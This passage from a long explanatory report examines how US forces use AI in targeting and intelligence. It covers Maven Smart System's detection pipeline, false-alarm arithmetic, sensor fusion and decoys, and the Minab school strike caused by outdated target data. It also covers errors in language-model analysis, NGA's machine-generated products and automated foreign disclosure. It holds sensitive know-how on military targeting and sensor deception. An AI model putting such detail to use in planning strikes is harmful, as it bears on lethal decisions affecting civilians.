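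A more aggressive rule would move one hour of flying time each day to the valley with more detections. After four days, the drone would spend all ten hours in the east. The west would then produce no detections, so the software would have no new evidence that it had made a mistake.

Useful features can reinforce such a loop. Thomas and colleagues' thermal imager can be instructed to report faint, low-confidence detections in one part of its view. This helps when an intruder is probably nearby, but an equally faint shape elsewhere may go unreported. Their central module can also use prior knowledge of where targets tend to appear to choose which areas to leave briefly. If that knowledge came mainly from earlier detections, the module would be more likely to look away from places it had seldom watched.

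Instructing the software to reduce uncertainty counteracts the loop if its estimate of a place becomes less certain the longer that place goes unwatched. This is why SAPIENT's camera returns to the secure area. The loop is more dangerous when the software rewards detections or treats a lack of them as proof that nothing is there. Concentrating on one valley may still be right, since the enemy may have put most of its launchers there, but the number of detections alone cannot establish this.

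### Keeping some looks outside the software's control

The simplest correction is to divide detections by the hours spent looking. In the example, this would show that the two valleys are equally active, as long as somebody still watches both.

A force can use random sampling to check areas that its software would otherwise ignore. If it has 50 looks a day and randomly assigns five of them among 20 such areas, each area has a one-in-four chance of a look on any day and about a 13 percent chance of going a whole week without one. The enemy cannot predict these looks, but a brief look can easily miss a camouflaged launcher, and the five looks are no longer available for urgent questions.

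A commander could also reserve some sensor hours for people to assign and prevent the software from reclaiming those hours. An officer might use them to follow up a patrol's report that the software ranked low. The reserve adds little if officers choose where to look from the software's display, because they will tend to overlook the same things it does. It is also hard to protect in a crisis, when leaving any hour unused seems wasteful.

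A log of rejected sources would record what the agent could have queried, what it chose and what it expected to gain. The U.S. Army manual already told staff to track each requirement until they satisfied, merged or dropped it, but that record covered questions rather than sources. If the battery turned up in the western valley, investigators could see whether the agent had considered and rejected a radar there. They would need a separate inventory to find sources the agent had never considered. The log would help only after a mistake unless someone read it during the operation.

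As a related safeguard, SAPIENT's sensors can report blocked views and tampering, and its central module can warn the operator when a gap in coverage makes its assessment of a threat uncertain. Thomas and colleagues included the sensor alerts in their live demonstration, but without metrics it cannot show how reliably they work. Random looks, reserved hours and source logs make sense as answers to the feedback loop, but the reasoning behind them does not establish how much sensor time to set aside. An exercise could measure this by hiding launchers in both valleys and comparing how many the staff find with no random looks, with five a day and with ten.

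## Turning sensor data into detections in Maven Smart System

A satellite may take thousands of pictures of a valley in which only a few vehicles matter. US forces increasingly use Maven Smart System to find those vehicles. The platform takes in data from many sensors, displays the objects that image-recognition models have marked, and adds the ones that people accept to a list of targets.

### From drone video to 100,000 users

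The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, after its drones had for years recorded more video than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, whose interviews are the source for much of the project's history. Special operations forces in Somalia received the first models at the end of 2017, found them useless and disconnected them. They later found some value in the software. During one raid, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

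Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. That year Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, began working with Palantir and others on a single map to show the detections. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that the work was controversial within Cukor's team. The services already had many digital maps, but Cukor wanted one with AI built in. Palantir's prototype became Maven Smart System.

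The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find "points of interest" for Ukrainian forces, a term that avoided implying that the United States was choosing targets in the war. It sent them 70 points on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports a five-year contract to serve thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a specialised field. All the combatant commands now use the platform, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January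 to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but he did not say how often someone has to log in to count as a user. The Marine Corps gave a narrower figure of about 5,500 Marines using the system in one month. An agreement of 1 October then opened it to every Marine command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

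NATO bought its own version of Maven Smart System in the spring of 2025. The system reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO has approved it for its classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The centre's commander said his staff had used it in an exercise to automate the script and the opposing force's moves, a different task from detecting launchers in images. Poland also intends to buy the platform, and Ukraine uses it to help intercept Russian attack drones, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

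### One detection, step by step

Suppose a satellite photographs the northern road, and one of the vehicles on it is a missile launcher. The picture reaches Maven along with drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the copy of Maven at Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* takes that figure from Manson's reporting. The figure is a count of connections and doesn't show how recent each source was or how many repeated one another.

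When an image-recognition model finds a close enough match, a yellow box appears around the vehicle on the analyst's screen. Someone has to set the threshold for a match. With a looser threshold, the model detects more launchers but also mislabels more fuel trucks as launchers.

The platform displays the box on a map with data from other sensors, and software or an analyst has to work out which reports concern the same vehicle. Suppose a receiver picked up a radio signal from the battery fifteen minutes before the photograph. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could have travelled 10 kilometres in that time, so any truck within an area of about 314 square kilometres might have sent the signal. With a gap of one minute, the area shrinks to about 1.4 square kilometres. Attaching the signal to the wrong truck can be worse than leaving it unattached, because two pieces of evidence then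 appear to link an unrelated truck to the battery.

Next, a person checks the label. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The program had correctly detected a tank, but the tank could no longer fight, and firing at such a wreck in a war would waste a rocket.

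A confirmed label does not make an object a proper target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform, lists the steps soldiers practised after identifying an object: locating it, filtering the candidates down to lawful and valid targets, ranking those, and assigning them to firing units. Maven also sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike on the same screen.

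People can go through these steps slowly or very quickly. According to Kraus, one officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### From gathering data to judging it

Before Maven, an analyst checking the launcher might have compared printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that going from detection to strike used to involve "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections between them. At another conference he said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems.

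Cukor has said that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, which would leave eighteen minutes for analysis in a ten-hour shift. This is his recollection, not a time study, but there would be a lot of time to save even if gathering took a much smaller share. At the proportions he gives, software that halved the gathering time would free almost five hours of an analyst's shift. A headquarters could use those hours to examine each object more carefully or to process more objects, and the officials who praise Maven mostly cite the number of targets.

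Probasco notes that without Maven Smart System, the army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes lack easy access to commercial and military satellite data. Stanley says commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite pictures now receive them within minutes, with the detections already marked.

On the other hand, when she fetched radar reports herself, she knew where they came from and how old they were. With the joined map, she starts from a symbol that software has already assembled, and she has to check its sources to learn whether the radar report dates from this morning or last week. The staff can also more easily forget about data that the platform does not hold, because they no longer have a separate terminal which, though a nuisance, reminded them to look elsewhere.

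### What the cell of 20 people matched

The most quoted measure of Maven's efficiency is a staffing comparison from Probasco's study, which CSIS repeats. Probasco writes that the 18th Airborne Corps demonstrated that roughly 20 people in its targeting cell could match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members" and had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

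Probasco does not define "performance" here, and the claim has no endnote. The word could mean the number of targets handled in a day, the minutes between detection and firing, or something else. She most likely means speed and volume, since the general in charge judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. She reports no comparison of how often the two cells chose the right target.

Her evidence comes from a visit to one development exercise and interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who worked on the platform. They knew it well, but many also had reason to be proud of it. The corps fired at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy who moved and hid.

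The two head counts may also cover different kinds of people, since the 2,000 seems to include everyone who supported the 2003 cell, while the 20 includes only those who sat in the corps's cell. At least 21 companies helped to build the corps's system, and some of their engineers worked alongside the soldiers during exercises. A fair comparison would count such supporters in both figures or in neither. The claim is still decent evidence that software can remove a lot of copying and telephoning, but it does not mean that a headquarters could do the same work with 1,980 fewer people.

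Army leaders now want firing units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, a total that includes decisions to dismiss a target.

### Why most of a good model's detections can be wrong

Working faster helps a targeting cell only if most of the detections on its screens are correct or someone removes the false ones. The share that is correct depends heavily on how rare the object is. Suppose a set of images contains 100,000 objects, including 100 launchers, and a model finds 90 percent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It would flag 90 launchers and 999 other objects, so only about 8 percent of its detections would be correct.

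The model marks 90 launchers and misses 10. It also marks 1 percent of the other 99,900 objects, which comes to 999 false alarms. The share of its flags that are right is:

90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8 percent

An official could truthfully say that this model finds nine in ten launchers, or that it classifies 99 percent of all objects correctly. The second figure is of very little use, because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9 percent of objects.

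The same model's flags are far more accurate where launchers are common. If earlier intelligence has narrowed the search to 1,000 objects that include all 100 launchers, the model still flags 90 of them but only 9 of the other 900 objects, so 91 percent of its flags are right. Directing sensors well therefore improves the accuracy of detections as well as the coverage. Engineers can also make the model stricter. If a stricter setting, used before the search is narrowed, found 70 launchers and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the other objects, 41 percent of the flags would be right, but the force would miss 20 more launchers.

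Even at 8 percent, the model is useful because the analyst has 1,089 objects to check instead of 100,000. Checking them at a minute each still takes about 18 hours. The danger is that she, or an officer further along, may treat a box as a finding rather than a suggestion to look.

### What a second sensor adds

Combining sensors, which military writers call sensor fusion, can remove most of these false alarms. If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, software that keeps only the objects both sensors flag will retain 81 of the 90 launchers and about 10 of the 999 false alarms. Then 89 percent of the flags are right, but the force misses 19 launchers instead of 10.

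If the staff instead kept anything that either sensor flagged, they would find 99 of the 100 launchers, along with almost 2,000 false alarms. A commander who fears a surprise attack may prefer this rule for deciding where to look again, but it would be a reckless basis for a strike.

The improvement to 89 percent depends on the two sensors making independent mistakes. If the first model's false alarms are mostly long trucks carrying pipes, a second image model may well flag the same trucks. The table shows how the result changes as the second sensor repeats more of the first one's mistakes while still confirming 90 percent of the launchers.

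| False alarms that the second sensor repeats | Launchers flagged by both | False alarms flagged by both | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (independent) | 81 | 10 | 89 percent |
| 10 percent | 81 | 100 | 45 percent |
| 50 percent | 81 | 500 | 14 percent |
| 100 percent | 81 | 999 | 7.5 percent |

Even a one-tenth overlap makes most of the flags wrong. When the overlap is complete, the second sensor filters out nine real launchers and no false alarms, so the force would do better without it.

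Such overlap can easily arise by accident. Two models may have been trained on the same labelled pictures, or two databases may contain copies of the same old entry. A camera and a signals receiver are less likely to make the same mistake because they measure different things. A list of 179 data sources is therefore a poor guide to how well a command can confirm a detection. The analyst who validates a label acts as another sensor, but if she has only the same blurred picture, she will probably share some of the model's errors.

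An enemy uses decoys to cause shared errors on purpose. Suppose it sets out 50 that fool each sensor as often as a real launcher would. The first model's results barely change, since it flags 45 decoys on top of 999 ordinary false alarms. But about 40 decoys also get past the second sensor, which had cut the ordinary false alarms to 10, so the share of correct flags falls from 89 to 62 percent. As a force gets better at removing ordinary mistakes, enemy deception will cause a larger share of those that remain.

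### Published accuracy figures

Few accuracy figures for real military models are public, and the published ones rarely include both rates the calculation needs. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came disproportionately from deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere.

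A figure such as 60 percent could mean that the model found 60 of every 100 tanks, or that 60 of every 100 boxes contained a tank. The figure for the early work in Somalia is clearer because it concerns the detections themselves, more than half of which were wrong. A model with 40 percent of its detections right would still be five times as good on this measure as the one in the launcher example.

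Weather and battle damage also change what a model has to recognise. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Training one model could take 10,000 labelled pictures, and in 2021–22 the developers narrowed more than 1,500 models to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed a model getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched models off when accuracy dropped. This is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on someone noticing the drop, and many false detections are much easier to notice than a launcher the model has stopped marking.

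All these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment, but it gives no error rates. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the models that US forces used against Iran in 2026 would score.

### Counting targets in Iran

Officials have published counts of targets struck in the Iran campaign. Two days into the war, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. In his statement, Caine did not mention Maven. He described months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets, and "hundreds of pre-planned targets".

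According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike those 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before the platform existed. "Help" could mean anything from finding a launcher that morning to matching a bomber to a bunker that had been on file for years. Defense One (2026), drawing on CENTCOM's list, reported that the initial targets included headquarters, missile sites, command centres and air defences. Some of these can move, but planners could have listed many of them long before the war. The first-day figure is therefore poor evidence of how many new targets Maven can find in a day.

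Later totals fit this reading. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the thirty-eighth day, and an earlier edition gave about 6,000 after thirteen days. The average after the first day was roughly 320 a day. A force working through a prepared list would start fast and then slow down, although a shortage of weapons or of remaining targets would have the same effect. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson estimates that the platform can process far more targets than this, about 1,000 a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 afterwards.

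None of these numbers measures accuracy, because a target counts as struck when a weapon hits the place on the list, even if the list was wrong about what was there. To measure accuracy, investigators would have to take a random sample of the struck places and establish independently what each one was at the time.

### A school in an old database

The difference had deadly consequences on the first day of the campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated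 Defense Intelligence Agency data. Because the error was in choosing the location, a simple count of targets struck could include the school as a success.

The evidence that the site had changed was years old. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that commercial satellite pictures showed new walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football field and bright paint a year later. An analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Although Maven had more than 150 data inputs by then, the officers who relied on it still had the old classification.

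Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. CNN's sources, however, said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts may concern different software. Both rely on anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not released its own findings.

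The inquiry also found human causes. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets, and no one from the civilian-harm teams, which the Pentagon had cut, reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

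Software can check the age of evidence more easily than it can recognise a launcher in snow. It could keep a building off the target list until someone has examined a recent picture of it, and show the date of the oldest fact behind its classification. If CNN's sources are right, though, a warning of this kind already existed and people clicked past it. A hard block would be safer, provided that an officer who has to finish a thousand targets by morning cannot lift it.

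## Machine-written analysis and its distribution

An analyst who doubts whether a vehicle is a missile launcher can ask for a better picture, but a picture will not show why the enemy moved it there. To explain that, she has to infer what the enemy intends, consider what else could account for the same facts and state how sure she is, and she may not learn for years whether she was right.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces US intelligence from imagery and maps. In June 2026 its associate director for operations, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, said that computer vision helps analysts know which images to look at, while the analysts supply the expertise to pinpoint "what it means", according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Language models blur this division of work because they can also write the explanation.

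### Evidence that fits every explanation

Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that the SA-20 battery moved to cover an attack and a 70 percent chance that it moved for maintenance. A new picture shows fuel trucks beside the launchers. Fuel trucks would accompany either move, so the estimate should stay at 30 percent, even though the picture is consistent with an attack.

Another picture shows vehicles carrying spare missiles. The analysts would expect to see these in 60 percent of attacks but in only 10 percent of maintenance moves. The chance of an attack then rises to 72 percent:

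(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

A language model asked for signs of an attack may list both pictures as support, and the longer list will look more convincing. The analyst also has to check how well each item fits the maintenance explanation and consider the possibility of a decoy, which these figures leave out.

### From a question to a draft in Maven

CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes three of the tools in Maven Smart System that are built on language models. Maven Threads lets users analyse uploaded documents. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. With Maven Logic, staff can build and test language-model functions without writing code. These descriptions come from the manufacturer and do not establish how well the tools work.

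An analyst might ask such an assistant why the SA-20 battery moved. A typical system first searches stored reports for relevant text. It splits the reports into short passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the language model perhaps the ten passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. If the best evidence that the battery moved for maintenance is a report that a repair depot has ordered hydraulic parts, and that report never mentions the SA-20, the search may rank it fortieth and the model will answer without it.

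Faster searching is still very useful to an agency with more text than its staff can read. The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, expects AI to be "much faster" at tasks that now take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). To judge the benefit, the agency would also need to know how often the search misses a report that an analyst would have found.

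Next, the model condenses the passages. A sentence such as "a source with no reporting record said the launchers had possibly left by Monday" can easily become "the launchers left on Monday". The shorter version omits the doubt about the source, the doubt about the event and the possibility that the launchers left before Monday. A quick reader may miss all three changes because none is a glaring error.

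Sean Batir, Maven's former chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from image-recognition models and find patterns that emerge over time. He also said they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.

Patterns in detections may, however, come from the detector's errors. If an image model keeps mistaking pipe trucks for launchers, and the pipe trucks use the northern road every Tuesday, the language model will report that launchers appear there on Tuesdays. Chance also produces patterns. A search across 20 roads and seven days of the week tests 140 combinations. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking unusual when nothing is going on, about seven will look unusual. An analyst can test a suspected Tuesday pattern by writing down a prediction and checking it the following Tuesday.

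Finally, the model drafts an assessment. A 2023 Palantir demonstration showed an analyst asking an assistant about battlefield conditions and receiving information along with proposed courses of action. CSIS notes that the demonstration illustrated planned capabilities. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described a working connection in which drone detections enter Maven and an AI agent turns them into "insights" and suggests what to do next. If the same software interprets the evidence and suggests the response, an officer can easily fail to ask whether the interpretation was right.

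The volume of text makes thorough checking difficult. In a court declaration of June 2026, the Pentagon's Cameron Stanley said that a government version of xAI's Grok was processing nearly two billion tokens a day, or up to six million pages. That total probably includes reports given to the model as well as text it generates. Even so, 10,000 people each reading 100 pages a day would cover only a sixth of six million pages.

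### What US analysts have to show

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015, requires US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. These rules apply to the finished assessment, so a language model's draft should have to meet them before an agency issues it as analysis.

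A machine-written sentence may cite a genuine report that does not support it. The best large test of this problem involves news rather than intelligence. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent and major errors of accuracy in 20 percent. These were consumer assistants from mid-2025 searching the open web. An assistant restricted to vetted reports may do better, and newer models probably do, but the test shows that access to sources does not ensure that an assistant will represent them accurately.

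Models that answer from memory can invent facts. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a benchmark published in April 2025, in which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model. When asked about things that did not exist, some models invented details up to 94 percent of the time. If an intelligence analyst mistyped a unit number, for example, a model might supply a commander and a base for a missile battalion that doesn't exist.

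The HalluLens rates do not predict how often a model will invent something when it has been given the relevant reports, and the models tested are now old. Their wide range still shows how much can depend on which model a headquarters uses. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight in May 2026, and that its strategy requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of release. An error rate measured in spring may therefore be for a model that analysts no longer use by autumn.

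Directive 203 also gives analysts a scale for expressing uncertainty. "Roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence is a separate measure of how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, or low confidence that an attack is very likely.

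A language model can express a probability in the correct words without having a sound basis for it. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and chatbots estimated their own scores before and after several tasks. Asked to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches, Google's Gemini predicted about ten correct answers, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14. The people were overconfident too, but they were better at lowering their estimates after a poor performance. The chatbots were older than those of late 2026, and identifying sketches is very different from judging an enemy's plans, but the result is still a good reason to test a model's stated confidence before giving it any weight.

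An agency could test whether a model's confidence is justified by collecting a hundred of its "very likely" judgements and counting how many came true. If only 60 did, the model was overconfident. But the agency needs to learn what happened in each case, and if a commander acts on a warning and no attack follows, nobody can be sure the warning was right.

A single short sentence can mix fact with judgement, as in "The battery is repositioning to cover an attack." A better draft would state that a radar bearing at 2 a.m. places the battery on the northern road, and then give a separate judgement about why it went there. Stored records also need to keep fact and judgement apart, as in the warship scenario, because NGA feeds its analysts' observations back into its AI systems, according to Baker.

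### Three reports from one witness

The directive's rule on sources matters most when several reports agree, because they may all come from one person. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a liaison officer on Monday that the launchers have left their base. The officer files a report, and an allied intelligence service summarizes it, attributing the news to "a local contact". The shopkeeper also tells a friend, and by Wednesday a news site is quoting "residents".

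All three reports reach the same platform through different data feeds. Software that removes duplicate documents keeps them all because their dates, authors and wording differ. A language model then retrieves them and writes that three sources confirm the departure, most recently on Wednesday, although the only observation was made by one person on Monday.

The error greatly changes the estimate. Suppose that before any report arrives, the analysts put the chance that the launchers have left at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a witness like the shopkeeper would report a departure 80 percent of the time if it had happened and 20 percent of the time if it had not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four. One report brings them to 4 to 4, or 50 percent, and three bring them to 64 to 4, or about 94 percent.

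| What lies behind the three reports | Odds that the launchers have left | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent witnesses | 64 to 4 | 94 percent |
| Two independent witnesses, one repeated | 16 to 4 | 80 percent |
| One witness, repeated twice | 4 to 4 | 50 percent |
| A story that the enemy would spread in either case | 1 to 4 | 20 percent |

On the directive's scale, the analyst should write that there is a "roughly even chance" the launchers have left, but the machine's draft would support "very likely". A planner could reasonably send aircraft over the base if the estimate were "very likely" and refuse to if it were "roughly even chance".

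The last row covers deliberate deception. If the enemy would spread the story whether or not the launchers had left, the story is no evidence of where they are, however many outlets carry it. Deception is rarely this certain in practice, and an analyst who treats every agreeable report as a plant will learn nothing from any of them.

Circular reporting predates language models, but automatic distribution gives it more ways to occur. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* notes that data and detections from the agency's part of Maven feed into multiple other platforms. This makes the information easier to reach, but one mistaken detection can also appear in several systems, each listed as its source.

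The remedy is to count witnesses instead of reports. The platform could require every item to identify the original observer or sensor and the time of the observation, even if the reader sees only a code. A language model could help by comparing details across reports and suggesting which ones share an origin. When the origin is unknown, the cautious rule is to treat agreeing reports as one. But if three separate witnesses had missing records, that rule would leave the estimate at 50 percent when it should be 94.

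### "100 percent machine-generated"

The most quoted claim about machine-written intelligence comes from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed NGA until November 2025. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, a March 2026 Tom's Hardware article, reports his statement that Maven would begin sending "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commanders by June 2026. The article gives no source for the date and describes Whitworth as NGA's director four months after he left.

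Whitworth said the quoted words in a talk in Washington a year before the supposed deadline. Breaking Defense published the first-hand account, *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*. Station HYPO, a website that reposted the article, dates it to 5 June 2025. In that account, Whitworth describes products that NGA had already begun to circulate and sets no deadline, so the quotation is not evidence of a plan for June 2026. That date may have come from a different statement or from a mistake about the year.

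The products he described are geospatial intelligence, which covers imagery and information tied to places. NGA puts a border around each one with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". The label also records whether a machine examined the image or distributed the product. Software fills in these details from the contents of each product. Whitworth said commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know the machine's role so they can assess the product and perhaps ask further questions.

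Whitworth did not list the types of product, and NGA declined to release the template or its full wording. NGA has separately described advances in "auto reporting", which draws on observations that analysts and software have stored as structured data. Such a report might state that six launchers were at a site at 9 a.m. Software could produce it by filling in a form, without a language model. Explaining why there were six is much harder, and nothing in Whitworth's description indicates that the labelled products do this.

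Machine-generated products were therefore reaching senior readers by June 2025, although outsiders do not know how many. There is less evidence that commanders were receiving machine-written judgements of intent by June 2026. In Baker's account from that month, an analyst still supplies the meaning. *Rear Adm. Michael Baker* (Edwards, 2026) adds that Baker already used AI agents in his own work and hoped that future ones would help to train him, neither of which amounts to letting them issue assessments. Whitworth said in 2025 that for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a person may need to double-check the model.

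The label is a good idea, but as Whitworth describes it, it shows only which steps a machine performed. A commander would also want to know how often the machine is wrong about a particular kind of object in particular weather. NGA has started a separate accreditation process for models, with formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card" for each one. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported in 2025 that the agency had accredited two models. Linking each labelled product to the test results on the model's card would make the label far more informative.

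Commanders also need time to ask further questions. In NGA's *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Whitworth said the agency had sustained a nearly eightfold increase in "key publication rates" over three years. If the same officials read all the publications in the same number of hours, they can spend only about an eighth as much time on each as before.

NGA (2026) told Congress that it has staff embedded at every combatant command and most warfighting headquarters, so readers there have someone to ask about a machine-written report. An embedded analyst who has the necessary access can look up the image behind the report or call whoever maintains the model.

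### Deciding what allies may see

Before US staff send an assessment to an ally, someone has to decide whether that country may have it. The US government calls this step foreign disclosure. It protects sources and collection methods, but CSIS describes it as notoriously slow. A warning about the SA-20 battery could arrive after the allied aircraft have taken off.

Maven includes a tool called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. According to the Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, it provides one place to track disclosure policy and to process requests, includes a "policy library" that runs on a language model, and automatically distributes releasable products to partner networks. An officer could ask the library which rules cover sending a radar location to Poland and get an answer with the relevant passages, instead of searching through the rules herself.

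Finding a rule, deciding that it permits release, and sending the product are separate steps. In the description, a language model helps with the first and software does the last. The description does not specify who decides on release, or whether a product counts as "releasable" because an officer approved that item or because it matched a category that someone had approved earlier.

Wrongly releasing an intelligence product is harder to correct than wrongly withholding one. Suppose that of 1,000 products, 900 are safe to share with allies and 100 are not, and the software misjudges 2 percent of each group. It withholds 18 products that allies should have received and releases two that they should not. An officer can still release the 18 late but cannot recall the other two, and either one might reveal where a sensor is or that an agent exists.

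Facts can also be harmless separately and revealing together. One product might give the battery's position at 2 a.m., and a second might mention that clouds covered the area all night. An ally who reads both can infer that the United States found the battery with something other than an ordinary camera. Software that checks each product separately against the policy would miss this. A sensible arrangement would automatically release routine categories, such as positions of aircraft that partners can already see on their own radar, and send anything with a new source or an unusual combination of facts to an officer. Some of the delay would remain, though, for the products most likely to be urgent.

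Faster sharing also speeds up circular reporting, because an ally may repeat an American conclusion in an assessment that comes back through another feed. The shared product should therefore include the code for the original observation and any label marking the text as machine-generated. Otherwise the allied analyst may mistake a machine's draft for a US colleague's considered view and repeat it under her own name.

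### Chinese work on language models for intelligence

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is exploring the same uses, but the public evidence is mainly research papers, patents and purchasing records. The clearest early example is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's openly available Llama model to gather and process intelligence and answer operational questions. They added about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for a language model. In their June 2024 paper, they claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had defined performance or whether any unit was using the model.

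The Insikt Group, the research arm of the US security company Recorded Future, examined patents, procurement documents and Chinese military writing for *Artificial Eyes* (2025) and judged that the PLA had very likely adapted foreign and Chinese models for intelligence tasks. A patent application is decent evidence of what the applicant wants to build, but weak evidence that analysts rely on the result.

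More recent purchasing records point in a similar direction. According to Tom's Hardware, a February 2026 review by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology covered thousands of PLA procurement requests, including some for AI decision-support systems and tools for manipulating information. The Tom's Hardware summary does not distinguish language models from other AI, and a request shows only what a unit wanted to buy. None of this work includes error rates from Chinese intelligence staffs, so there is no sound basis for ranking their machine-written analysis against that of American staffs.

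## From intelligence to courses of action

An assessment that the SA-20 battery has probably moved is of little use to a commander until planners work out how to respond. They draw up courses of action for the commander to choose from, each a plan for which forces do what, where and when. Software can now produce thousands of them in an hour. The best public evidence on their quality comes from three US Air Force experiments in 2025.

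### How a moved symbol becomes a list of options

Suppose a continuous system moves the battery's symbol to a hill beside the northern road, where its missiles would cover a route that six aircraft are due to fly that evening. The staff have set the software to start planning whenever a known threat comes within range of an approved route, so it begins looking for alternatives before anyone asks.

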